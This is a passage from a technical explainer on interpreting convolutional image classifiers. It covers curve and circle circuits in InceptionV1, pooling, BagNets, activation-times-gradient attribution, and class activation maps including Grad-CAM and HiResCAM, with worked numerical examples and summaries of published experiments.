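where $R_\delta$ turns an offset through the angle $\delta$. Suppose someone rotates the picture about $p$ by $\delta$. Each curve response moves to a new position on the ring and to the channel for the new orientation, where it meets the same weight as before. The total stays the same, so the output is invariant even though every input is tied to one orientation. In the real network the symmetry is approximate, since the curve detectors are unevenly spaced and a square grid cannot turn through arbitrary angles.

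This circuit differs from the union of dog heads in how many copies of the detector must be active. A dog faces one way at a time, so one active copy should be enough for the union. A full circle activates all the curve detectors together, each in its own place. The constant $b$ helps set how many must be active. Suppose there are eight curve detectors, each responding with 1 when active, with weights of 1 and $b=-2$. A whole circle then produces an output of 6, half a circle produces 2 and a single arc produces 0.

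In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah and colleagues found this arrangement at several scales in InceptionV1. Detectors for small curves combine into detectors for small circles in one layer, and detectors for larger curves combine into detectors for larger circles in a later layer. The same inputs can also be combined to detect other shapes. A channel that gives more weight to curves facing away from the centre detects what the researchers call an evolute. Similarly, edge detectors can combine to detect a small circle if the edges run around the centre, or diverging lines if the edges point away from it. Identifying what a channel detects therefore requires knowing where its weights are placed as well as which inputs are strongest.

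Colour-contrast detectors for green and purple combine in a similar way. A ring of them with the green sides facing inwards detects a green centre with a purple surround, and a ring with the green sides facing outwards detects the reverse.

Other circuits merge one kind of variation and keep another. A horizontal line detector has positive weights from colour-contrast detectors whose colours differ across the line, whatever the hues, and negative weights from those whose colours differ along it. It merges the hues but preserves the angle. Larger curve detectors also preserve the angle. They have positive weights from detectors of smaller curves with a similar orientation at each point along the arc, and negative weights from detectors of curves with the opposite orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account in *Curve Circuits* by setting the weights of an artificial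 network by hand. Its curve detectors responded to drawn curves much as InceptionV1's do, across a range of radii and orientations. This is stronger evidence for the proposed mechanism than pictures of the weights, because it shows that the mechanism is sufficient to produce the behaviour. The other circuits are selected examples.

### Oriented detectors from unoriented inputs

High-low frequency detectors show the reverse step. Each one responds to a change from fine detail to a smooth pattern in one direction. That direction could come from inputs that are already directional, or from non-directional inputs placed on different sides of the receptive field.

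*High-Low Frequency Detectors* traced the weights and found the second arrangement. The strongest inputs to every detector in the family came from the same two groups of channels, one for fine detail and one for smooth patterns. In tests with drawn patterns, each group's response depended on how fine the pattern was and hardly at all on its angle. If $H$ and $L$ are the responses of the two groups, a simplified detector for direction $\theta$ is

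$$D_\theta(p)=\max\Big(0,\;b+\sum_r W_\theta(r)\,\big[H(p+r)-L(p+r)\big]\Big)$$

with positive weights on one side of the centre and negative weights on the other. Turning this pattern of weights produces the rest of the family.

The same analysis found matching groups in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a version of ResNet-50. Some of these networks lack InceptionV1's narrow intermediate step, which reduces the number of channels at this point and might have made its two groups look unusually distinct.

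In the high-low circuit, one set of unoriented inputs feeds many oriented outputs. Olah and colleagues describe the contrast circuit as "literally the same weight pattern transposed", meaning that many oriented inputs feed one unoriented output. The network sometimes uses both patterns in succession. It builds detectors for colour on one side and black and white on the other, then arranges some of them in a ring to detect a black-and-white centre with a coloured surround.

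The next layer also merges opposite high-low frequency detectors. Channel 345 in mixed3b, which detects vertical boundaries, has strong positive weights from detectors for fine detail on the left and from detectors for fine detail on the right. In the simplified formula, reversing the direction reverses the sign of every weight. With $b=0$, adding the two detectors' outputs therefore gives an absolute value, as it did for the edge filters.

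### One detector at many positions

A convolutional layer has no need for separate channels at different positions, but it still has to combine responses from them. Suppose a vertical edge produces this map in one channel:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&3&0&0\\0&4&0&0\\0&3&0&0\\0&2&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Pooling over two-by-two blocks gives

$$\text{max: }\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\3&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{average: }\begin{pmatrix}1.75&0\\1.25&0\end{pmatrix}$$

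Over the whole map, the maximum is 4 and the average is 12/16, or 0.75. If a second, identical edge appeared in the last column, the maximum would stay at 4 and the average would double to 1.5. If instead the bottom unit fell from 2 to 0, the maximum would still be 4 and the average would fall to 0.625. Max pooling measures the strongest evidence for the feature, while average pooling measures the total amount. A single response of 12 in an otherwise empty map would give the same average as the original edge.

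This matters most at the end of a classifier with global average pooling. Averaging and the linear classifier can change places, so the logit equals the average of the scores that the classifier would give each position separately:

$$y_k=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\Big(b_k+\sum_c v_{k,c}A_{c,i,j}\Big)$$

This average can rank a small object's class below another class. On a 7-by-7 grid, a class that scores 30 at one position and 0 elsewhere averages 0.61, which is less than the average for a class that scores 1 everywhere.

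Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. The network classified only 7.2% of them correctly, but in 38.9% the true class had the highest score at one or more positions on the grid. The second figure is higher partly because a single such position is enough for an image to count, so the gap does not show how many errors a different pooling rule would correct.

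Averaging can also combine weak evidence from many positions into a correct classification. In Karjauv's tests on ordinary ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50 classified 80.3% of images correctly, although the correct class scored highest at only 33.7% of the positions overlapping the object's bounding box. Karjauv recommends choosing a pooling rule based on the failure one wants to avoid. The options are average pooling, max pooling and rules that keep only the few strongest positions. Changing the rule would also change what the network learns.

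### BagNets as the limiting case

In an ordinary classifier, the layers before global average pooling combine information from large parts of the photograph. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, removed most of this earlier combination to see how much accuracy would remain. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 in which most of the three-by-three filters become one-by-one filters. Each position in the last layer can then respond only to a patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, in a photograph 224 pixels wide. A linear classifier scores every patch for every class, and the logit is the average:

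$$y_k(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}s_k(x_n)$$

where $x_n$ is one of the $N$ overlapping patches and $s_k$ is its score for class $k$. The arrangement of the patches has no effect on this sum.

The effects of separate changes to the image also add up exactly. If the changes $\delta_i$ are more than a patch width apart, then

$$y_k(x)-y_k\Big(x+\sum_i\delta_i\Big)=\sum_i\big[y_k(x)-y_k(x+\delta_i)\big]$$

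Brendel and Bethge point out that, for such a model, an image of five unconnected wheels contains more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle. In real images, fingers in front of a greenish background counted as evidence for a tench, because people photograph this fish while holding it up.

With 33-pixel patches, the correct class was among the five highest-scoring classes for 87.6% of ImageNet images. With 17-pixel patches the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. Earlier classifiers that counted hand-designed local features had reached about 75%. The size of the patch scores had a small effect on accuracy. When Brendel and Bethge replaced each score with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, the 33-pixel model lost only three to four percentage points at the best thresholds.

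These results were surprising in 2019 and raised the possibility that ordinary networks also classify by adding up evidence from small patches. Brendel and Bethge tested this by masking separate parts of an image, first one at a time and then all together. In VGG-16, a 16-layer classifier from 2014, the effects of the single masks nearly added up to the joint effect when the parts were more than 30 pixels apart. In deeper networks, including ResNet-50, the sum was further from the joint effect. They concluded that many ImageNet networks work at least partly like BagNets.

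Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, trained networks with small receptive fields, fixed their weights, and added further layers that could combine features from distant positions. They trained the added layers on either correctly arranged features or features whose positions had been shuffled, which leaves each local feature intact. With correctly arranged features, the added layers improved accuracy a little on ImageNet and greatly on line drawings. With shuffled features, the improvement on ImageNet disappeared.

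The effect of shuffling at test time also varied widely between classes. Zebra, brain coral and rapeseed, which have distinctive surfaces, were among the least affected, while water tower and horse cart were among the most. Even for the drawings, receptive fields wider than 47 pixels added little. Farahat and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks use the arrangement of features to build parts of intermediate size, and found no evidence that they assemble the global shape of an object.

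In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) cut photographs into grids of tiles and shuffled the tiles. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 83% of its original accuracy with a three-by-three grid but only 28% with a six-by-six grid, while people kept 76% with the finer grid. A more modern training procedure raised ResNet-50's figure on the same grid to 62%, so the weakness does not come from the architecture alone. The test does not isolate the network's use of how parts are arranged, because the smaller tiles are about 37 pixels wide, so the cuts run through most 33-pixel patches and would disrupt a BagNet as well. Burgert and colleagues interpret the drop as reliance on local shape.

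*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test, in which the same 16 tiles form one object in one arrangement and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A model scores only if it recognises both. The three BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, close to chance, and ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. The best vision transformers, which can exchange information between distant patches in every layer, approached human performance, but a transformer trained conventionally on ImageNet labels scored only 23.6%. BagNets therefore show that a model can solve much of ImageNet by adding up patches. Ordinary convolutional networks use some spatial arrangement, but much less than people do.

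### How the credit for one edge is scattered

An edge in a photograph usually crosses many positions, and at each one it excites several channels tuned to similar angles. Suppose an edge crosses ten positions of an early layer and excites three channels at each. If the edge contributes 1.5 to a logit, its 30 units receive 0.05 each on average. A feature detected by one channel at one position that contributes 0.3 would rank above every one of those units, although the edge contributed five times as much in total.

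How the network merges the copies also affects which units receive credit. In the idealised complex Gabor, moving the stripes by half a cycle turns off the active first-layer channels and activates their negatives. The credit moves to different first-layer channels, while the complex Gabor's activation and contribution in the next layer can stay the same.

Pooling has a similar effect on positions. In the small map above, average pooling weights every unit equally, so the edge's credit spreads along its length in proportion to the activations. Max pooling over the whole map passes on only the response of 4, so the two responses of 3 receive no credit through that channel, even though either would replace the 4 if the 4 were absent.

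The same evidence also appears in successive layers. When curve detectors excite a circle detector, attribution credits the evidence to the curve detectors in one layer and to the circle detector in a later one. Adding the two amounts would count the evidence twice, so any total for a feature must use units from a single layer.

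## Activation times gradient: crediting channels and positions

To add up the credit for a feature that spans many units, an analyst first needs a number for each unit. The most common choice multiplies the unit's activation by its gradient. For class $k$, the contribution of the unit in channel $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$R_{c,i,j}=A_{c,i,j}\,\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial A_{c,i,j}}$$

where the last factor is the rate at which the logit $y_k$ changes with that activation.

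This estimate is popular partly because it takes little compute. One forward pass gives every activation, and one backward pass gives the gradient of one logit with respect to all of them. Ablating the units of ResNet-50's last convolutional layer one at a time would take more than 100,000 forward passes.

Researchers call this method gradient times input when it is applied to pixels. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, class it with other first-order methods, which replace the network with a linear approximation. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses a closely related method for language models. It multiplies the gradient by the difference between two activations to estimate the effect of replacing an activation from one input with the corresponding activation from another. The formula above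 is the special case in which the replacement is zero.

### When the estimate is exact

Suppose that only global average pooling and a linear classifier follow the layer. The gradient of every unit in channel $c$ is then $v_{k,c}/HW$, the class weight divided by the number of positions, whatever the activations are. The contributions add up to

$$\sum_{c,i,j}R_{c,i,j}=\sum_c v_{k,c}\,\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}A_{c,i,j}=y_k-b_k$$

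The contributions sum to the logit minus the classifier's bias $b_k$, which belongs to no unit. Each contribution equals the drop in the logit from setting its unit to zero.

In earlier layers, ReLUs and max pooling stand between the unit and the logit. As long as no ReLU switches on or off and no max-pooling window changes its largest entry, the rest of the network still computes a linear function plus a constant:

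$$y_k=\beta_k+\sum_{c,i,j}A_{c,i,j}\,\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial A_{c,i,j}}$$

The constant $\beta_k$ collects the effects of all the later biases. Activation times gradient extends this linear function to zero activation, where it may no longer apply.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, warn that the estimate can overshoot. For example, suppose that a unit with activation $a$ affects the output only through $y=\max(0,a-1)$. At $a=1.1$ the output is 0.1 and the gradient is 1, so the unit receives a contribution of 1.1, eleven times the whole output. (Their own example places the activation just below the threshold, where the gradient is actually zero. The problem arises just above it.)

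Without biases, $\beta_k$ is zero, and the contributions in any layer add up to the logit no matter how many ReLUs follow. Individual contributions can still be wrong, because setting one unit to zero may switch some of those ReLUs on or off and change the logit by more or less than the unit's contribution.

Real networks have biases. ResNet-50 also uses batch normalisation, which in a trained network subtracts a fixed amount from each channel and rescales it, and so acts partly as a bias. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) describes a way to track the contribution of these biases by multiplying each one by its gradient and drawing the results as separate maps. For a photograph of a gazelle, most of these maps highlighted the animal, but the bias map for the last convolutional layer was strongest around the edges of the image, which was clearly an artefact.

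### Adding over positions or over channels

A layer's contributions form a block of the same shape as its activation tensor. Channel attribution adds them over positions, and spatial attribution adds them over channels:

$$R_c=\sum_{i,j}R_{c,i,j}\qquad\qquad R_{i,j}=\sum_c R_{c,i,j}$$

The channel sums and the spatial sums add up to the same total. Apart from scale and bias, the spatial sums in the last convolutional layer are the values of a class activation map, a widely used type of heat map.

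Consider a layer with two channels on a 2 by 2 grid, followed by global average pooling and a linear classifier without a bias. One channel detects edges and the other detects floppy ears:

$$A_{\text{edge}}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}\qquad A_{\text{ear}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

For the class "Labrador retriever", the edge channel has a weight of 0.1 and the ear channel has a weight of 1.5. The channel means are 2 and 1, so the logit is

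$$0.1\times 2+1.5\times 1=1.7$$

Each unit's gradient is its class weight divided by four, which is 0.025 for edges and 0.375 for ears. Multiplying by the activations gives the contributions:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Channel total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge channel | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Ear channel | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Position total | 0.05 | 1.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.7 |

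The edge channel has a total activation of 8 and the ear channel 4, so a ranking by activation would put edges first, although the ear channel contributes 1.5 of the 1.7. For another class, with a weight of 1 on edges and 0 on ears, the same activations would give the edge channel a contribution of 2 and the ear channel a contribution of 0.

### When positive and negative credit cancel

Now add a third channel that is an exact copy of the ear channel, but give it a weight of −1.5. The logit falls to 0.2. The three channels receive 0.2, 1.5 and −1.5, while the top-right position receives

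$$0.05+1.5-1.5=0.05$$

A heat map of the positions is now completely flat, even though removing either ear channel would change the logit by 1.5, more than seven times its current value. Trained channels are unlikely to be exact copies, but any two that respond at the same position and have weights of opposite sign will partly cancel in this way.

In the last convolutional layer, contributions from different positions in the same channel cannot cancel. The channel's activations are never negative after a ReLU, and its gradient is the same at every position, so all its contributions have the same sign. In earlier layers the gradient can vary by position, so contributions can cancel. High-low frequency detectors, for instance, have positive weights from fine-detail channels on one side and negative weights from the same channels on the other. If a fine-detail channel has an activation of 4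 on the left, where its gradient is 0.2, and 2 on the right, where its gradient is −0.2, its contributions are 0.8 and −0.4. The channel total is 0.4, which doesn't show that the right side contributed negatively.

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) calculated contributions to the highest logit in ResNet-50 for 50,000 ImageNet photographs. For each channel, they summed the positive and negative contributions over positions separately. In early layers, channels with large positive totals tended to have large negative totals too, but this correlation weakened in later layers. They suggest that this may be because edges and textures are strongly correlated across neighbouring positions, and early channels need both signs to remove the repetition.

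For these measurements they used a method that averages gradients over several versions of the image, because they found activation times gradient prone to noise. But the cancellation comes from summing over positions, so it affects both methods. A net total for each channel can leave out most of the channel's effects, especially in early layers. Reporting the positive and negative totals separately preserves more information. In the three-channel example, the top-right position would have 1.55 for the class and 1.5 against it.

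### The interfaces of 2018

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used both sums in interactive diagrams of InceptionV1. For the spatial version, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues computed the contribution of every position in several layers to all 1,000 classes. They compressed each position's 1,000 numbers into a few dimensions to draw a single map covering many classes, whereas ordinary heat maps show the evidence for one class at a time. A reader who pointed at a position could see which classes it supported most.

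The channel version displayed the channels that contributed most to a class, each with a feature visualisation of what it detected. Pointing at a channel showed a heat map of its activations. One diagram let readers use channels from mixed4d to compare the net evidence for "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat" in a picture of a puppy and a kitten. Activation times gradient makes this comparison simple, because a channel's contribution to the difference between two logits is the difference between its contributions to each logit.

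The same calculation works between hidden layers. If $B$ is an activation in a later layer, the contribution of an earlier unit to it is

$$A_{c,i,j}\,\frac{\partial B}{\partial A_{c,i,j}}$$

This let readers select a position in one layer and see the related positions in other layers. They could also select a channel and see which lower channels contributed to it and which higher channels it supported. For example, they could trace the floppy-ear detector down to simpler shapes and up to the detectors that used it.

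Max pooling made the spatial maps noisy because the largest activation in each window receives all the credit. The windows in InceptionV1 also overlap, so some positions belong to more windows than others and the gradients form a checkerboard pattern. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues changed the calculation to share each window's gradient among its units in proportion to their activations and to cancel out the checkerboard.

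Suppose that a window has the activations 0, 3, 0 and 4, and that the gradient of the logit with respect to the pooled value is 1. With the true gradient, the unit with activation 4 contributes 4 and the unit with activation 3 contributes nothing. The first change gives these units 4/7 and 3/7 of the gradient, so their contributions become 2.29 and 1.29. The resulting map is smoother and easier to read, but the contributions now total 3.57 instead of 4 and no longer describe how the network would respond to a small change.

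*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls both sums "extremely lossy". Even together, they don't determine how much each channel contributes at each position. Suppose an ear channel and a fur channel each contribute 1 in total, and the left and right positions also contribute 1 each. The totals are the same whether the ear channel contributes only on the left and the fur channel only on the right, the reverse, or each channel contributes 0.5 at both positions.

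Distinguishing these cases would require the contributions of single units, but Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues thought that even the long tail of channels with slight effects would take hours to inspect.

### Features that depend on each other

A feature's share of the output is hard to define when its effect depends on another feature. Suppose that a later detector responds only when an ear and fur appear together, and that its output is

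$$y=\max(0,\;e+f-4)$$

where $e$ and $f$ are the activations of the ear and fur channels. If both are 3, the output is 2. Both gradients are 1, so activation times gradient gives each channel 3, for a total of 6. Ablating either channel reduces the output to zero, so each has an ablation effect of 2, for a total of 4. Neither total matches the output.

An analyst could instead start with both activations at zero and raise them one at a time. Raising $e$ to 3 has no effect while $f$ is zero, and raising $f$ to 3 then increases the output by 2, so the fur gets all the credit. Raising $f$ first would give all the credit to the ear. The division of credit depends on the order, and nothing in the network makes either order the correct one.

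Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues acknowledged that one might consider attribution fundamentally flawed for this reason. They replied that an interface could display how much the answer depends on the path, and that some kinds of attribution suffer less than others. They thought attribution between adjacent layers was well founded because the mapping is "essentially linear". In their experience, attribution was also much more consistent between high-level features and the output than between the input and the output, but they gave no measurements of this.

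### How well the defence has held up

#### Adjacent layers

The claim about adjacent layers is nearly correct for a single convolutional layer. The linear account is accurate when a detector is clearly active but gives little information when it is silent. The circle detector in the earlier example has eight curve inputs of 1, weights of 1 and a bias of −2, so its output is 6. Activation times gradient gives each curve a contribution of 1, and removing one curve does lower the output by 1. Removing all eight lowers it by only 6, because the ReLU stops at zero. If only one curve is present, the detector is off and its gradient is zero, so the curve receives no credit even though it brings the detector closer to responding.

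In InceptionV1, consecutive modules are not quite adjacent in this sense. Several of a module's branches reduce the number of channels and apply a ReLU before their main filters, so a path from mixed4c to mixed4d can cross two ReLUs.

Hesse and colleagues support the claim with an experiment on polysemantic channels in ResNet-50. They split the channels according to contributions from the preceding layer, and this separated the concepts, which would have been unlikely if the contributions were meaningless.

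#### Late and early layers

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) tested whether credit from later layers falls in the right part of a picture. They arranged four photographs of different classes in a 2 by 2 grid, choosing ones that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. For each class, they measured the share of positive credit that fell on the correct photograph. Credit spread evenly over the grid would score 25%.

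At the pixels, activation times gradient was almost as likely to place positive credit outside the correct photograph as inside it. At the last spatial layer, it placed most of the positive credit inside. An extended version of the work, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), covers seven networks, including InceptionV1, and shows steady improvement from the input to the final layer. This agrees with what Olah and colleagues reported from experience.

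Part of the improvement comes from the task getting easier. Rao and colleagues point out that a method applied to the last spatial layer has to explain only the small part of the network that follows. The activations there also correspond to larger features, which are better localised. The test does not measure whether credit within the correct photograph went to the ear or to the grass beside it.

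In a stricter version of the test, Rao and colleagues disconnected the photographs so that three of them could not influence the logit. Activation times gradient gave these three almost no credit at any layer. This was guaranteed, because the logit's gradient is zero with respect to anything that cannot influence it, but several methods that average gradients over the whole grid failed the test.

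Smoothing can partly remedy the noise in earlier layers. In VGG networks, a family of classifiers without shortcut connections, replacing each contribution with a weighted average of its neighbours greatly improved the results for the input and middle layers, apparently because the scattered positive and negative values had hidden a consistent pattern. Smoothing did not help in ResNets or in a VGG network with batch normalisation. Rao and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation centres the values around zero, which makes the sign of each contribution close to random and moves much of the real evidence into the biases. ResNet-50 also uses batch normalisation, so its early contributions probably need the same caution.

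#### One channel at a time

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested channel totals in InceptionV1. For each of 100 photographs and each method, they took the ten highest-scoring channels across all nine modules and correlated the scores with the drop in the leading logit when they removed each channel separately. The average correlation was 0.92 for activation times gradient, 0.07 for activation alone, and 0.79 for conductance, their own method, which follows the gradients along a path from a black image.

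They warn that the test favours activation times gradient, since removing one channel is much like measuring a gradient over a large step. The result is still informative because an ablation takes the channel all the way to zero, so the high correlation means the linear estimate usually remains accurate over that distance for a single channel. The result does not show that late layers are more reliable than early ones, because Dhamdhere and colleagues did not report the layers separately. Each method was also scored on its own ten channels, so the figures are not directly comparable.

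In a second experiment, they tested whether the credited channels were characteristic of a class. For each of four sets of five classes, they selected the channels with the highest scores for any class in the set and trained a simple classifier on those channels alone. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Method for choosing channels | Accuracy with 5 channels | Accuracy with 20 channels |
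|---|---|---|
| Activation | 47% | 60% |
| Activation times gradient | 57% | 84% |
| Conductance | 69% | 88% |

There were only about 20 test photographs per class, so the small gap between the last two methods at 20 channels may be due to chance. The advantage of both over activation alone is much larger. This comparison is not designed to favour activation times gradient, and conductance does better with few channels.

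#### Many channels together

Interactions matter most when several features change at once, which neither experiment tested. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) removed a random 5% of ResNet-50's 22,720 convolutional filters, more than 1,100 at a time. They measured the margin between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit, then tried to predict it by adding up one score per filter.

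Scores taken from removing each filter separately predicted the results with an average correlation of only 0.34. None of the gradient-based scores they tried did better. One of these multiplies each weight in a filter by its gradient and adds up the products. By the chain rule, the total equals

$$\sum_{i,j} z_{c,i,j}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_{c,i,j}}$$

where $z_{c,i,j}$ is the filter's output before batch normalisation and the ReLU, and $y$ is the margin. This is channel attribution, measured slightly earlier in the layer.

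Shah and colleagues also fitted the scores to the results of 100,000 random removals for each photograph. On new removals, the predicted effects had a correlation of 0.65 with the measured effects. Additive scores can therefore predict joint effects much better than single ablations suggest, provided they are estimated from joint effects. They still leave more than half of the variation unexplained. Some of that may be estimation error, since each photograph requires 22,720 scores, and some must come from interactions that separate scores cannot represent.

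This test is much harsher than the one Olah and colleagues had in mind, because it removes filters from every layer at once and gives the later layers inputs unlike any in training. Attribution from a single late layer should be less affected, and in the last convolutional layer the effects of removing channels add up exactly. For a middle layer such as mixed4d, which is followed by three more modules, a channel's contribution better predicts the effect of removing that channel alone than the effect of removing it along with twenty others.

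## Heat maps over positions and what a position stands for

A heat map enlarges the grid of position totals to the size of the photograph. Readers tend to conclude that the network chose its answer because of whatever lies under the bright area. This conclusion is safe only if each cell's number measures what that cell contributed and the cell depends mainly on the patch of photograph beneath it.

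### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping, or CAM, for networks that end in global average pooling and a linear classifier. The map for class $k$ is

$$M_k(i,j)=\sum_c v_{k,c}\,A_{c,i,j}$$

Apart from scale, these are the position totals of the exact linear case. The map depends on the class. In a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

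Zhou and colleagues tested whether the maps could locate objects when the network had been trained only on image labels. They kept the part of each map above 20% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. The network made five guesses per image, and a guess counted only if both the class and the box were right. A version of InceptionV1 modified to end in a 14 by 14 grid failed on 43.0% of ImageNet images. The original, with its 7 by 7 grid, failed on 49.3%, although it was slightly better at classification. They attributed its higher localization error to the coarser grid. Replacing average pooling with max pooling in the modified network raised the error to 45.3%. They had predicted this because average pooling raises the class score when the network responds to more of the object, while max pooling counts only the response to the most distinctive part.

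CAM requires a weight that connects each channel directly to each class. VGG-16 has no such weights, because three fully connected layers follow its last convolutional layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, substituted the channel's gradient, averaged over positions:

$$\alpha_{k,c}=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial A_{c,i,j}},\qquad G_k(i,j)=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_c\alpha_{k,c}\,A_{c,i,j}\Big)$$

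Grad-CAM's final ReLU removes positions that count against the class. If only global average pooling and a linear classifier follow the layer, the gradient is the same at every position, and Grad-CAM reproduces the positive part of the CAM map up to scale.

In the same localisation test with a single guess, Grad-CAM on an unmodified VGG-16 had an error rate of 56.5%, compared with 57.2% for a VGG network that Zhou and colleagues had rebuilt and retrained for CAM. CAM did slightly better with five guesses. Grad-CAM's main advantage was that it did not change the classifier, whereas rebuilding VGG-16 for CAM had raised its classification error from 30.4% to 33.4%. Selvaraju and colleagues could also apply Grad-CAM to networks that write captions or answer questions about images. They found that in ResNets the maps became much less specific to the class in shallower layers.

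Most software then rescales each map to give its brightest cell the value 1, so a class with hardly any support can have a spot as bright as the winning class's. Brightness can therefore be compared within a map but not between maps. The maps also don't show evidence against the class, because the ReLU has already removed it.

### What averaging the gradient costs

Grad-CAM applies one weight to a channel's whole map, which is a problem when the later layers use the channel differently at different positions. Suppose that a channel has an activation of 3 at each of two positions, and that only the left one affects the logit:

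| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient | 2 | 0 |
| Average gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 3 |
| Activation times gradient | 6 | 0 |

Grad-CAM assigns both positions the same value, although the gradient at the right one is zero. If the gradients were 2 and −2, their average would be zero and the channel would contribute nothing to the map, while the element-wise products would be 6 and −6. The two methods can also give different totals. With activations of 3 and 1 and the gradients in the table, the Grad-CAM values add up to 4 and the products to 6.

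Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed leaving out the averaging. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and sums over channels, which gives the position total $R_{i,j}$ from activation times gradient. It is exact at the last convolutional layer whenever a single fully connected layer follows, even if that layer gives each position its own weight. With global average pooling, all positions in a channel share one weight, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map at the last layer of InceptionV1 or ResNet-50, once negative values are removed and the maps are rescaled. They can differ in earlier layers of these networks and in networks that give each position its own weight. In VGG-16, and in earlier layers of any network, HiResCAM is only a linear estimate,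 but it assigns zero to any position whose gradient is zero in every channel.

To compare Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on networks where they differ, Draelos and Carin modified two standard classifiers, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, by replacing global average pooling with one fully connected layer. They showed online workers pairs of maps for 250 combinations of image and class, without naming the methods. For most classes, the workers judged the Grad-CAM highlights to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the named object. For dogs, they chose the Grad-CAM highlight as bigger in 71% of answers and the HiResCAM highlight in 14%. The Grad-CAM maps also overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. In the ResNet-34 variant, the overlap averaged 31.8% of the combined area, compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM.

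For these networks, however, the HiResCAM map shows the terms that add up to the logit, so the maps that people found better focused were less accurate. Draelos and Carin argue that overlap with the object should never be used to test an explanation, because a network may recognise trains by the tracks or boats by the water, and an accurate map would then highlight those. In chest scans, they found cases where Grad-CAM made it look as if a network had based a lung finding on the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

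Some methods weight channels without using gradients. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) enlarges a channel's map to the size of the photograph, rescales it to run from 0 to 1 and uses it as a mask. The channel's weight is the class score of the masked photograph minus the score of a black image. *Ablation-CAM* (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) instead removes the channel and measures how far the class score falls. Both methods need a forward pass for every channel, or 2,048 for the last layer of ResNet-50. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes several successors that save time by grouping channels or using simpler masks. Both methods still apply one weight to a channel's whole map, so they share Grad-CAM's problem. Score-CAM's weight also depends only on where the channel is active, so two channels with identical maps receive the same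 weight even if one raises the class score and the other lowers it.

### How much of the photograph a cell depends on

Even an exact contribution is assigned to a grid cell, and the cell's activation vector depends on more than the pixels directly beneath it. The cell's theoretical receptive field contains every pixel that could affect that vector. Each layer of three-by-three filters extends this field by one pixel on every side, so after three layers it is seven pixels wide.

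Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked how much influence each of these pixels has. They measured influence by the gradient of a unit with respect to the pixel and defined the effective receptive field as the region where it is not negligible. The simplest case is a one-dimensional network with filters three values wide and all weights equal to 1. The gradient then equals the number of paths from the pixel to the unit:

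| Layers | Paths from each pixel |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1 |

After three layers, the central pixel has seven times as much influence as the outermost ones. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so the centre has 49 times the influence of a corner. With more layers, the profile approaches a Gaussian, or bell curve. For $n$ layers of filters $k$ values wide, the theoretical width and the standard deviation of the bell curve are

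$$n(k-1)+1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

With $k=3$ and 24 layers, the theoretical field is 49 pixels wide and the standard deviation is 4. With 96 layers, the theoretical field is 193 pixels wide, almost four times as much, but the standard deviation only doubles to 8. The effective field therefore covers a smaller fraction of the theoretical field as the network gets deeper.

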